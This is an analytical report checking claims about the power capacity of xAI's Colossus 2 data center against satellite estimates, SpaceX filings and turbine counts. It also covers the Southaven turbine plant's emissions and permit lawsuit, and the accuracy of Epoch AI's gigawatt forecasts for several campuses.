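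Both posts appear in the Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which the site 3DTested reposted. The article dates Musk's announcement to Monday, January 19, but the post it reproduces is from the previous Saturday. By Sunday, some news outlets were reporting the milestone as fact. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* (2026) reported in its headline that xAI had passed 1 gigawatt.

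SpaceX's registration document later confirmed Epoch AI's view that Colossus 2 had not reached one gigawatt in January. The two groups of chips that xAI could have had running there by then account for at most 430 megawatts in total.

### Too little cooling, even in winter

Epoch AI estimated the site's cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts, probably from a satellite image taken on January 13. According to Epoch AI, the image showed that xAI had added an array of large fans beside the building since October, and that it was almost complete. Two similar arrays seemed to be under construction. xAI had also installed more air-cooled chillers, batteries and gas turbines.

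An analyst could have estimated in January how many chips that much cooling would support. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had reckoned that 200 megawatts of cooling was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s:

350 MW / 200 MW × 110,000 ≈ 190,000 chips

That is about a third of 550,000. SpaceX's later figures make the shortfall larger. They imply about 1.9 kilowatts of server power for each GB200 and 2 kilowatts for each GB300, so 550,000 chips would need 1,050 to 1,100 megawatts for the servers alone. Switches and other computing equipment would add 14 percent, for a total of about 1,200 to 1,250 megawatts, around three and a half times the cooling that Epoch AI saw.

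The cooling capacity of Colossus 2 depends on the weather because all of its cooling releases heat into outdoor air. Heat passes faster from a warm coil to cold air than to hot air, so the same fans can remove more heat in January than in July. Manufacturers' ratings usually assume a hot day, so xAI could have argued that an estimate of cooling capacity based on them was too low for a Memphis winter. Epoch AI anticipated this objection, saying that the cooling would be inadequate "even in winter conditions".

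The cooling model can also be off by a factor of two, which Epoch AI attributes to the operator's choice of fan speed. Doubling the January estimate gives 700 megawatts, which is still far too little to run 550,000 chips at full power.

But the most generous cooling estimate, 700 megawatts, is nearly enough for a site with a *facility power* of 1 gigawatt, which is the broadest meaning of Musk's claim. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, such a site has about 714 megawatts of computing equipment. The cooling evidence was therefore stronger against the chip count than against the claim of one gigawatt.

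xAI could also have installed all 550,000 chips and run them below full power, and no estimate of cooling can rule that out. Only a count of the chips could, and SpaceX didn't publish one until months later.

Tom's Hardware quotes no response from xAI. It reports only an answer generated by Grok, the company's chatbot, that the launch might be happening in phases, which turned out to be a fair description.

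### SpaceX's figures for each cluster

In the amended registration document that SpaceX (2026) filed on June 1, the company described Colossus 2 as a series of clusters:

| Part of Colossus 2 | Chips | "Compute power" | Time to bring online |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 91 days |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days |
| Next phase | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Not yet fully operational |

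SpaceX gave no date for any of the three. It wrote that it expected to bring the next phase online. Four and a half months after Musk's post, the company was claiming 220,000 chips and 430 megawatts for the clusters it had finished at Colossus 2. Even with the next phase, the minimum total would be only 440,000 chips, or 80 percent of the 550,000.

How much was running on January 17 depends on when the second cluster started. Epoch AI now places it in April 2026, when an image showed the first fan array complete and working. In that case, only the first cluster, with 210 megawatts, would have been running in January. But SpaceX says the second cluster followed the first and took 64 days. Epoch AI believes the first was online by October 19, 2025, so if xAI began work on the second immediately, it could have finished around December 22. The second cluster's start might have prompted Musk's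 post.

The January estimate of cooling makes the earlier date less likely. Epoch AI thought the site could remove 350 megawatts of heat, but the equipment in both clusters, including switches, is rated at about 490 megawatts. xAI could still have switched on both clusters and limited their power. The range for January is therefore 210 to 430 megawatts of server power, and the lower end fits the images better.

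SpaceX probably counted the 91 days for the first cluster from about the time it began installing computers. Counting back 91 days from October 19 gives July 20, and SemiAnalysis mentions a post by Musk that showed some racks already in place that month. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues date the project to March 7, 2025, 226 days before October 19, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and two neighboring sites. If the cluster had come online 91 days after that purchase, it would have been running in early June, but Epoch AI found in an image from September 8 that the gas turbines meant to power the site were still not fully connected.

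SpaceX compares the 91 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt "greenfield" data center, one built on empty land. Colossus 2 started with an existing warehouse, and the benchmark presumably includes construction that the 91 days leave out. xAI took about seven and a half months to go from buying the warehouse to running 110,000 chips in it, based on SemiAnalysis's start date and Epoch AI's finish date. That is still very fast, and the figure doesn't depend on SpaceX's choice of starting point.

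### Could "gigawatt" have meant something else?

SpaceX has never withdrawn the claim. In its registration document, it calls xAI the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" means that the chips can work together as a single machine. SpaceX's definition of "gigawatt-scale" covers sites designed for about a gigawatt, so this version of the claim could be true of a site using much less.

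SpaceX also states that Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Musk might have been thinking of both sites in January. The table tests this using Epoch AI's figure of 340 megawatts of IT power for Colossus 1 and a peak PUE of 1.4 for both sites:

| What the gigawatt might have covered in January 2026 | If one Colossus 2 cluster was running | If two were running |
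|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, IT power | 239 MW | 490 MW |
| Colossus 2, facility power | 335 MW | 686 MW |
| Both sites, IT power | 579 MW | 830 MW |
| Both sites, facility power | 811 MW | 1,162 MW |

Only one of the eight figures reaches a gigawatt. It requires counting both sites, adding cooling and electrical losses, and assuming the second cluster was already running at full power. Musk's post named only Colossus 2 and called it a single training cluster, so this is a poor reading of what he wrote.

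The two sites also don't seem to have formed one training cluster when SpaceX filed the document, because Anthropic had by then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. The filing's 1.0 gigawatts is the combined capacity of both sites, and SpaceX doesn't say that they ever operated as one.

Planned capacity is a more natural explanation. People had been calling Colossus 2 a gigawatt site for months before it was one. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called it the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in the headline of their September 2025 article, although they counted about 200 megawatts of cooling there. They explained in the text that the gigawatt was still to come and listed ways xAI might find the floor space, such as making the 40-foot-high warehouse a two-story data center or putting up another building. But Musk wrote in his post that the supercomputer was "now operational" and gave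 1.5 gigawatts as the size of the next upgrade, so a reader would take the first gigawatt to be already there.

Musk may also have been counting power supply rather than chips. Bavto (2026), who writes for the data-center directory Baxtel, reports that Musk gave separate targets for the two on SpaceX's earnings call in August 2026. He expected computing capacity to be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, but his tentative target for power and cooling was 20 gigawatts, with about 15 more realistic. He also said the company aimed to have "far more power cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs", because GPUs, the AI chips, cost much more than the rest. If xAI followed that policy in January, its power supply would have exceeded the needs of its chips. That could explain the large number in his post, but not why he described it as a training cluster.

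The policy also strengthens Epoch AI's reply. A company that installs cooling before chips will usually have fewer chips than its cooling could support. The 350 megawatts should therefore be read as an upper limit on the power of the computers running at Colossus 2, which could easily have been lower.

### How the filing became part of the estimate

Today, a reader who looks up Colossus 2 on Epoch AI's site will find estimates that agree almost perfectly with SpaceX's filing. They agree because Epoch AI calculated them from it, multiplying SpaceX's "compute power" by 1.14:

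| Date on Epoch AI's page | Clusters included | SpaceX's figure | × 1.14 | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | First | 210 MW | 239.4 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | First and second | 430 MW | 490.2 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | First, second and next phase | At least 830 MW | 946.2 | 946 MW |

Epoch AI discloses this in its notes for each date, which quote the registration document and explain how it interpreted "compute power". Using the filing is the right choice for a database that aims to give the best current figure, but the first two rows aren't evidence that Epoch AI had measured Colossus 2 correctly from space.

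The dates in these two rows rely on satellite images. SpaceX did not say when each cluster came online, so Epoch AI matched the company's figures to images showing suitable equipment. For the first cluster, it also used earlier posts by Musk. Epoch AI adds that both power figures are consistent with its estimates of cooling, but its analysts had already read the filing when they wrote this, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

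The June figure differs because it describes a phase that SpaceX had only said it expected to finish. Epoch AI concluded that the phase was complete after calculating separately that the cooling equipment visible by then could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900. These are 10 percent and 5 percent below the 946 megawatts on the page.

These two calculations give the method some support, because they would have come out much lower if xAI had stopped building in April. But Epoch AI's analysts knew what total SpaceX was aiming for, and both results fall short of it. If the cooling estimate is exactly right, the site couldn't run all its chips at full power, and Epoch AI should have listed 850 megawatts. However, a 10 percent error is small for the cooling model, so analysts can't tell from the images whether the phase was finished or only nine-tenths finished.

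### Two estimates from before the filing

The fairest tests are estimates published before anyone outside the company could read SpaceX's figures. There are two such estimates of the site's size, one published by SemiAnalysis in September 2025 and one by Epoch AI in January 2026.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from August 22, 2025. They estimated the total cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, or about 1.7 megawatts per chiller, which they judged enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later disclosed a first cluster of about that size, matching their estimate. They made the estimate about a month before the earliest image in which Epoch AI believes the cluster was running.

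SemiAnalysis's estimate was closer for chips than for power. SpaceX gave 210 megawatts for the servers, and switches bring the total to about 239. The cooling has to remove that heat and a little more, perhaps 260 megawatts in all. SemiAnalysis's figure of 200 megawatts was therefore about a quarter too low if all the chips ran at full power, unless xAI added chillers between August and October. The firm still reached the right number of chips because it also assumed less cooling per chip, about 1.8 kilowatts rather than the roughly 2.4 that SpaceX's figures imply.

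SemiAnalysis may not have relied on chillers alone, either. It tracks chip sales, and it reported in the same article that xAI had allocations from Nvidia for the site. If it already knew how many GB200s xAI was about to receive, the chillers only confirmed the number. The free part of the article doesn't show whether SemiAnalysis knew this.

A second count supports the figure of 119 chillers. Epoch AI found 121 in the image from September 8, about two weeks later, and also estimated that they could support 200 megawatts. The similar counts are good evidence that the machines were there, but the agreement on 200 megawatts is weaker evidence for that figure, since both groups may have looked up the same chiller in the same catalogue.

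Epoch AI's January estimate is harder to check because SpaceX didn't say when the second cluster started running. If only the first was running, the site had 239 megawatts of computing equipment and 350 megawatts of cooling, as one would expect if the company builds cooling first. If both were running at full power, the equipment needed 490 megawatts, and Epoch AI's figure was too low by a factor of at least 1.4. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its IT power estimates to be closer than that.

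The main conclusion was not wrong in either case. Epoch AI only needed to know whether the site was closer to 350 or 1,000 megawatts, and a 40 percent error wouldn't have changed the answer. The same estimate would have been little help in determining whether the second cluster had started.

### When did Colossus 2 reach a gigawatt?

Epoch AI revised its own forecast before it replied to Musk. When it launched its database on November 4, 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 gigawatt in February 2026. That forecast seems to have followed xAI's schedule, since Epoch AI noted that xAI was projecting just 12 months for the build and dates the first clearing of land to February 28, 2025. In January 2026, using an image of the unfinished cooling, Epoch AI postponed the forecast date to May.

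Both forecasts appear to refer to facility power. The November announcement says so, and Epoch AI uses the same definition in its later comparison of how quickly sites reach a gigawatt. At a peak PUE of 1.4, its current figures for Colossus 2 convert to 686 megawatts of facility power on April 6 and 1,324 on June 15. The site must have passed 1 gigawatt between those dates, on about May 10 if growth was steady. On these figures, the February forecast was at least a month too early and the May forecast was right.

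This result is also partly circular, because the April and June figures come from the filing. SpaceX's quarterly reports provide a better check. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that the company had 1.4 gigawatts of "nameplate compute" as of June 30, 2026. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026) also takes the figure from the quarterly report. For comparison, Bavto gives figures from the company's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, of 400 megawatts in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.0 gigawatt in the first quarter of 2026.

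Bavto points out that nobody defined "nameplate compute" on the August earnings call. The term resembles "Nameplate Compute Draw", the registration document's measure of the "all-in" power of installed chips, excluding cooling. If the two are the same, the 1.4 gigawatts is closer to IT power than to facility power, and it counts all the chips xAI has installed, whether or not they are running. The figure also covers the whole company, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate for Colossus 2.

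The earliest figure helps separate the sites. In mid-2025, Colossus 2 had few or no working chips, so nearly all the 400 megawatts must have been at Colossus 1 and any smaller sites. If that part of the total stayed the same, subtracting it leaves Colossus 2:

End of March 2026: 1.0 GW − 0.4 GW ≈ 0.6 GW

End of June 2026: 1.4 GW − 0.4 GW ≈ 1.0 GW

Because SpaceX rounded its figures, each result could be off by about 0.1 gigawatts. For the end of June, the range is 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts, which includes Epoch AI's figure of 946 megawatts. For the end of March, the range is 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's figure of 490 megawatts for April 6 is just below it. xAI may have installed part of the next phase by then without having the cooling to run it. That would also help explain why SpaceX claimed 1.0 gigawatt for the two Memphis sites when the clusters it listed as finished added up to 560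 megawatts. The list included only the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1. The later chips there account for nearly 190 megawatts of the 440-megawatt difference, and a partly installed next phase could account for most of the rest.

The subtraction is uncertain because SpaceX's figure of 400 megawatts for mid-2025 is 18 percent more than the 340 megawatts Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 1 that July. The extra 60 megawatts could be computers at other sites, or SpaceX's "all-in" measure could be broader than Epoch AI's. If the measure is broader, SpaceX's 1.0 gigawatt at Colossus 2 would be about 850 megawatts on Epoch AI's measure, which is the same as Epoch AI's cooling estimate and a tenth less than the figure it published.

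Even so, the quarterly figures support the timing. Multiplied by 1.4, they put Colossus 2 at about 840 megawatts of facility power at the end of March and 1,400 at the end of June. The site therefore passed 1 gigawatt during the second quarter, most likely in late April or May. The forecasts can be scored as follows:

| Published | Source | Claim or forecast | What later figures indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
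| November 4, 2025 | Epoch AI | 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 | Too early by one to three months |
| November 4, 2025 | Epoch AI | Capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | About 1.1 million from June |
| January 17, 2026 | Musk | 1 GW already operating | 335 to 686 MW of facility power |
| January 17, 2026 | Musk | 1.5 GW in April 2026 | Facility power of 686 MW in early April |
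| January 19, 2026 | Epoch AI | 1 GW in May 2026 | Correct, or a few weeks late |

Epoch AI's forecast of computing capacity will probably turn out about 25 percent too high. Epoch AI's ranking, updated on November 6, 2026, lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power, the same as in June, which suggests that xAI has not brought another large group of chips online there since. That is slightly less than a gigawatt, but SpaceX's rounded figures are consistent with the site having passed one gigawatt in June.

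Musk's 1.5-gigawatt target has slipped the most. The April 6 image showed one of the large fan arrays in operation, another about half built, and a third just begun for the site's second building. Epoch AI now expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power around February 25, 2027, when it thinks a third building, which had half a roof in June, will be complete.

The new date is uncertain too, because it assumes cooling that nobody has seen yet. Epoch AI predicts from the building plans that xAI will add three more fan arrays. Together with the arrays already under construction, they would bring the site's cooling capacity to about 1,390 megawatts, less than the heat from 1,531 megawatts of computers. Epoch AI assumes that xAI will close the gap with mobile coolers. Without them, and allowing a tenth for heat from other equipment, the planned cooling would support about 1,260 megawatts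 of computers.

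## Counting turbines at the Southaven power plant

Colossus 2 runs on gas turbines about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In May 2026 the data center still had no grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought the site of an old power plant there in July 2025 and began bringing in turbines on trailers the next month. Over the following year, lawyers, journalists and analysts published turbine counts of 18, 27, 33, 46 and 59.

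A later disclosure makes it possible to check all of them. On July 30, 2026, MZX and state regulators concluded an agreement, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). Its appendix lists 69 turbines, with the model, capacity and arrival date of each. The last column of this table adds up those dates:

| Date described | Turbines | Present or running | How the count was made | State list |
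|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | Present or arriving | Emails from xAI's consultant | 18 |
| October 31, 2025 | 18 | Present | Aerial photographs | 18 |
| October 31, 2025 | At least 9 | Running | Thermal images from the air | 18 present |
| Late January 2026 | 15 | Running | Thermal drone | 27 present |
| February 9, 2026 | 27 | Present | Satellite image | 27 |
| Not given; published May 6, 2026 | 33 | Present | NAACP's lawyers | 33 on March 25, 54 on May 6 |
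| About May 2, 2026 | 46 | Present | xAI's reports to the state | 51 |
| May 13, 2026 | 59 | Present | Satellite image | 58 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | Present | State order | 69 |

### From 18 turbines to 27

xAI's consultant, Shannon Lynn, gave the first figures in emails to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ). The planned total rose from 16 turbines in mid-August 2025 to 18 on September 10. Lawyers for the NAACP obtained the emails through records requests and described them in the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026).

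They also had photographs from a SouthWings flight on October 31 to compare with the emails. The photographs showed 18 turbines, and thermal images from the same flight showed that at least nine were running. Five of the nine were SMT-130s, which have round exhaust stacks and which xAI also used in Memphis. The other four were TM2500s, which are larger and have rectangular stacks.

In December, Lynn told MDEQ that the first 18 turbines were operational. This is consistent with the thermal images, because an operational turbine may not be running when an airplane passes. According to the state order, an SMT-130 should produce 13 megawatts at Southaven and a TM2500 should produce 20 to 30, depending on the version. The nine hot turbines could therefore have supplied roughly 150 to 175 megawatts. The first group of chips at Colossus 2 needed 239 megawatts at full load, so either the chips were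 not all in full use that day or the camera missed some running turbines.

Lynn also wrote in December that nine more turbines would arrive by the 18th but would not run until xAI had fitted them with pollution controls. According to the state list, the last of the nine arrived on January 6, 2026. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit on April 14, was therefore right about the total of 27 but slightly wrong to date all the installations to 2025.

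Floodlight flew its thermal drone over the plant in late January and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Records it obtained showed that xAI had been using 18 since at least November. If the nine new turbines still lacked their controls, xAI was running 15 of its 18 available turbines, compared with at least nine in October.

The turbine counts also provide a more direct check than the cooling equipment on Elon Musk's January 17 claim that Colossus 2 was a gigawatt cluster. The 27 turbines had a combined nameplate capacity of 576 megawatts. The data center had no grid connection, and its batteries could only store what the turbines produced, so it could not have been drawing a gigawatt even with every turbine at maximum output.

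The drone images also make it less likely that xAI was running both groups of chips at full power in January. If the 15 hot turbines were all among the first 18, they could have produced about 280 to 325 megawatts. That is close to the estimated facility power of 335 megawatts for one group, and less than half the 686 megawatts estimated for two. However, turbines produce somewhat more in cold air, and the drone recorded only one moment.

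Figures for the plant's size appear to conflict because they use different measures of capacity. The state order lists each turbine's nameplate capacity and its expected output under local conditions. For all 27 turbines, these add up to 576 and 505 megawatts respectively. The NAACP's figure of 495 megawatts or more is close to the second total. Lynn put the first 18 turbines at 400.5 megawatts in one email and 354 in a later one, close to the order's totals of 405 and 364 for those turbines.

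### Why 33 became 46

On May 6, 2026, the NAACP, represented by Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), asked the court for an emergency order to stop the turbines. Earthjustice's press release, *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, put the total at 33, the original 27 plus six larger machines. Ben Grillot of SELC told the Mississippi Free Press that the lawyers had only recently been able to confirm the six. MDEQ then told a reporter that the real number was 46, according to Rozier's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*.

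The lawyers' count of 33 turbines was accurate for late March but about six weeks out of date when the NAACP filed its request, by which time the site had 54. The state list shows exactly 33 turbines only on March 25 and 26. If the count came from a flight, as SELC's earlier counts had, the airplane probably passed over on one of those days or within the following week, when only one more turbine arrived.

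MDEQ's figure of 46 came from xAI. The company notified the agency in early May that it had added 19 turbines between March 25 and May 2, including the six the lawyers had seen. SELC obtained the correspondence through a records request and shared it with WIRED, where *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reported the same total and a spreadsheet that appeared to show more than 500 megawatts of new capacity. Because WIRED and MDEQ relied on the same company report, their agreement doesn't make the number more certain.

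Even 46 was too low. According to the state list, 51 turbines had arrived by May 2.

The spreadsheet xAI sent in early May was probably the first 46 rows of the list that later became the appendix to the order. Turbines 28 to 46 in the order are 19 machines with a combined capacity of 535 megawatts, which matches WIRED's description. All but one have arrival dates between March 24 and May 2. Six other turbines that arrived on May 1 and 2 have higher numbers, so xAI seems to have entered them afterwards.

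xAI wasn't breaking a reporting rule. MDEQ told Rozier that the company did not have to notify it of additional turbines. But this meant that the regulator's count could be no more current than the company's last email, and a satellite image could be more up to date than the official figure.

### Cleanview's count of 59

Cleanview counted 59 turbines in an Airbus satellite image taken on May 13, a week after MDEQ gave the figure of 46. The state list has 58 for May 13. It has 12 more than MDEQ's figure because xAI's early-May report omitted a net five turbines and another seven arrived between May 3 and May 9.

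No regulator seems to have confirmed the exact figure of 59. The NAACP's lawyers were using it by mid-June, in Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI*, but may have taken it from Cleanview. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) gave 57 at about the same time, when the state list had already reached 60.

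Cleanview's count may differ by one because it mistook another large trailer for a turbine, or because it saw a turbine that had arrived but that xAI had not yet recorded. Two turbines on the list have arrival dates of June 9 and 10. The second is number 46, which xAI's early-May spreadsheet appears to have already included. If that turbine was on the site in May and xAI later changed its arrival date, Cleanview's count was correct.

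Cleanview's estimate of the plant's capacity was also close. It was about 1.3 gigawatts, 11 percent below the 1.46-gigawatt nameplate capacity of the 58 turbines on the list and 6 percent below their expected local output of 1.39 gigawatts.

Identifying the turbine models was harder than counting them. Cleanview's timeline has seven Titan 350 turbines operating in September 2025, but the state list shows seven SMT-130s, which have less than half the capacity.

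MZX supplied the information in the state list, and the order doesn't mention an inspection, so the photographs and the list can be used to check each other. The photographs support the list on October 31, February 9 and May 13, which is good evidence that the company reported its turbines accurately, if sometimes late.

The order stopped xAI from adding turbines after July 15, 2026, and set a retirement date for each turbine. Eleven had to shut down by August 28. The schedule allows up to 58 to operate in early December, and the last must stop by July 14, 2027. MZX has to report every two weeks which turbines it has deactivated, so future counts can be compared with a more current record.

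### Measuring the exhaust from a satellite

None of these counts measured pollution. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated the plant's output of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. They used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that observes the contiguous United States every hour and measures the nitrogen dioxide in the air between the ground and the satellite. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, about 20 times the area of the site, so it can't show individual turbines.

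The researchers first compared April to July 2025, before the plant opened, with the same months of 2026. Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometers rose by 50 percent. In 2025 the highest concentration was over the Memphis urban area to the northeast, but in 2026 it was immediately north of the plant, in the direction the wind usually blew. A Tennessee Valley Authority power plant also stands to the north, but its monitors measured emissions of only about 20 kilograms an hour in both periods. Winds were 15 percent weaker in 2026, but that change was too small to explain the increase.

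To estimate the plant's emissions, Gauld and colleagues then:

1. Discarded cloudy images and those taken in light winds, rotated the rest so that the wind always pointed the same way, and averaged them over two weeks. This strengthens a plume that may be too faint to see in a single image.
2. Subtracted the average pattern from December 2024 to June 2025, before the turbines arrived, to remove pollution from the rest of Memphis.
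3. Added up the nitrogen dioxide along lines drawn across the plume and multiplied by the wind speed, which gives the amount passing each line per hour.
4. Multiplied by 1.38 to include nitric oxide, the other main nitrogen oxide, which TEMPO doesn't measure.
5. Multiplied by 1.78, because the same method gave results that were too low by that factor at seven US power plants with monitors in their stacks.

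The satellite first detected a plume in December 2025, when the researchers estimated emissions of 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. From March to mid-August 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 and peaked at about 1,250 ± 235 in August. The ranges are one standard deviation.

For comparison, the researchers used the permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026 for 41 permanent turbines. Multiplying its hourly limits by the number of turbines of each model that Cleanview lists gives the total:

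17 × 0.66 + 16 × 1.38 + 8 × 1.70 ≈ 47 kilograms an hour

The plant's average emissions were 19 ± 4 times the permit limit, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 26. This ratio compares the temporary plant's pollution with what a permitted plant of roughly similar size would be allowed to emit. It doesn't mean that xAI exceeded a permit limit by that factor, since the permit covers turbines it had not yet installed.

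Most of the difference comes from pollution controls. The permanent turbines must have selective catalytic reduction, which uses a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines have it, all of them SMT-130s. The other 55 rely on injecting purified water to cool the flame, which cuts nitrogen oxides much less.

The largest uncertainty is in the final correction, a factor of 1.78. This factor ranged from 1.44 to 1.89 among the seven power plants, which were in remote places, and the researchers had to subtract the background differently in Memphis. But without any correction, the average would still be 489 kilograms an hour, ten times the permit level, so the conclusion that the temporary plant was much dirtier than the permitted one would still hold.

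The correction matters more for whether the turbines are dirtier than xAI's consultant reported. In May, Earthjustice put the potential emissions of 33 turbines at 2,508 tons a year, or about 260 kilograms an hour if they ran continuously. The six turbines added in March accounted for about 800 of those tons, or 0.46 grams for each kilowatt-hour they could generate. Gauld and colleagues inferred about twice that rate from the satellite data, 0.93 ± 0.18 grams per kilowatt-hour, for turbines without catalytic controls. Without the correction, their figure would be about 0.52, close to the plaintiffs' 0.46.

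The true rate may be higher than 0.93, because the researchers divided emissions by the turbines' full capacity even though they found signs that xAI was running only part of the fleet. If the turbines generated less electricity than assumed, they emitted more per kilowatt-hour. The plaintiffs had based their calculations partly on the consultant's emission rates, and the NAACP had warned in February that nobody was checking whether those rates were correct.

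By autumn, the plaintiffs alleged a higher figure of more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The satellite average would come to about 8,400 tons if it lasted a full year.

The dispute is about the 55 turbines without catalytic controls. Testing their exhaust could show who is right, but the state order requires tests only for the other 14, which are the cleanest on the site.

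TEMPO can also miss running turbines. It detected no plume from August to November 2025, although the aerial images of October 31 show at least nine turbines running. The random error in a single two-week estimate is about 210 kilograms an hour, which can easily hide the emissions of a few turbines. Gauld and colleagues note that TEMPO would not detect the plant if the plant emitted only what its permit allows.

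### The dispute over permits

As in Memphis, the lawsuit is about whether a turbine on a trailer needs an air permit. The Clean Air Act requires a permit before a company builds a source that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls. The NAACP calculates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

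xAI asked the state before it installed anything. On July 29, 2025, MDEQ replied that the turbines would be exempt as "mobile sources" if they stayed on their trailers and remained for less than 12 months. It also asked xAI to limit their emissions. xAI could therefore point to a written decision from the agency that enforces air rules in Mississippi. The state order of July 2026 went further, recording MDEQ's agreement that operating the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's requirements.

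The NAACP relies on the same federal definition that SELC cited in Memphis, under which a turbine on a vehicle can count as stationary. Its lawyers emphasize the size of the turbines, which weigh more than 200,000 pounds and are about 100 feet long, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a case summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. MDEQ did not change its decision after the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) January 2026 rule supported the NAACP's reading. The EPA referred Floodlight's questions about permits to state and local authorities.

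MDEQ also relaxed its 12-month condition. Because deliveries of the permanent turbines were late, the order lets 13 of the 14 SMT-130s run until December 31, 2026. Three of them can stay up to five months past the original deadline (Rozier 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). MDEQ justified the extension on the grounds that these turbines can meet the limits in the permanent permit. SELC objected that the agency had negotiated the order in secret, according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpacexAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*. The company said monitoring showed that the local air still met federal standards.

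In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's pollution lawsuit and have it dismissed, citing national security and the military's use of xAI's chatbot, Grok. Judge Debra Brown let the department join but ruled in October that the department could not end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

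On October 30 the judge also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that such lawsuits were unconstitutional. The judge wrote that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). MDEQ had based its exemption on that plan, so the ruling undercuts the state's decision as well as xAI's defense.

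The court has not yet decided whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act or what it would owe. The NAACP is seeking a penalty for each day of violation, and the list MZX gave the state dates the first three turbines to August 1, 2025.

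## Forecasts of when five campuses would reach one gigawatt

When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it forecast when five campuses would reach 1 gigawatt. It expected Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to do so in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, in March, Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, in May, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, in July. It marked Fayetteville as a borderline case. All five dates were too early. The forecast was off by one to three months for Colossus 2, probably two for New Carlisle, and about four for Abilene. Prometheus is unlikely to reach 1 gigawatt before 2027, and Fayetteville may never reach it.

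The forecasts were for total facility power, so each one depended on how much power a building would need and when it would start operating. The announcement gave no calculation for the individual dates. In its notes on construction times, Epoch AI says it assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install racks and networks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI waits for evidence of that equipment.

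Epoch AI's directory now lists IT power, so checking the forecasts requires converting its current figures to facility power. Epoch AI reports that facility power is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power across the sites in its database. The table converts the figures using Epoch AI's two default values for peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power), 1.2 and 1.4.

| Campus | Forecast | IT power that month, on current estimates | Facility power that month | 1 GW of facility power, on current estimates | Power figures from the company |
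|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW | 751–876 MW | March 2026 | Planned total only |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 321 MW | 385–449 MW | Not projected | None |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 368 MW | 442–515 MW | January to July 2027 | Target only |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW | 494–577 MW | November 2026 | 618 MW in September 2026 |

Even with a ratio of 1.5, all four campuses would be below 1 gigawatt in the month Epoch AI had forecast they would reach it. But only Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, has published a figure that can be used to check this result. For the other three campuses, the result compares Epoch AI's forecasts with its own later estimates.

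### New Carlisle, where there are few fans to count

The cooling model doesn't work at New Carlisle, where Amazon cools the servers directly with outside air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and other people's reporting.

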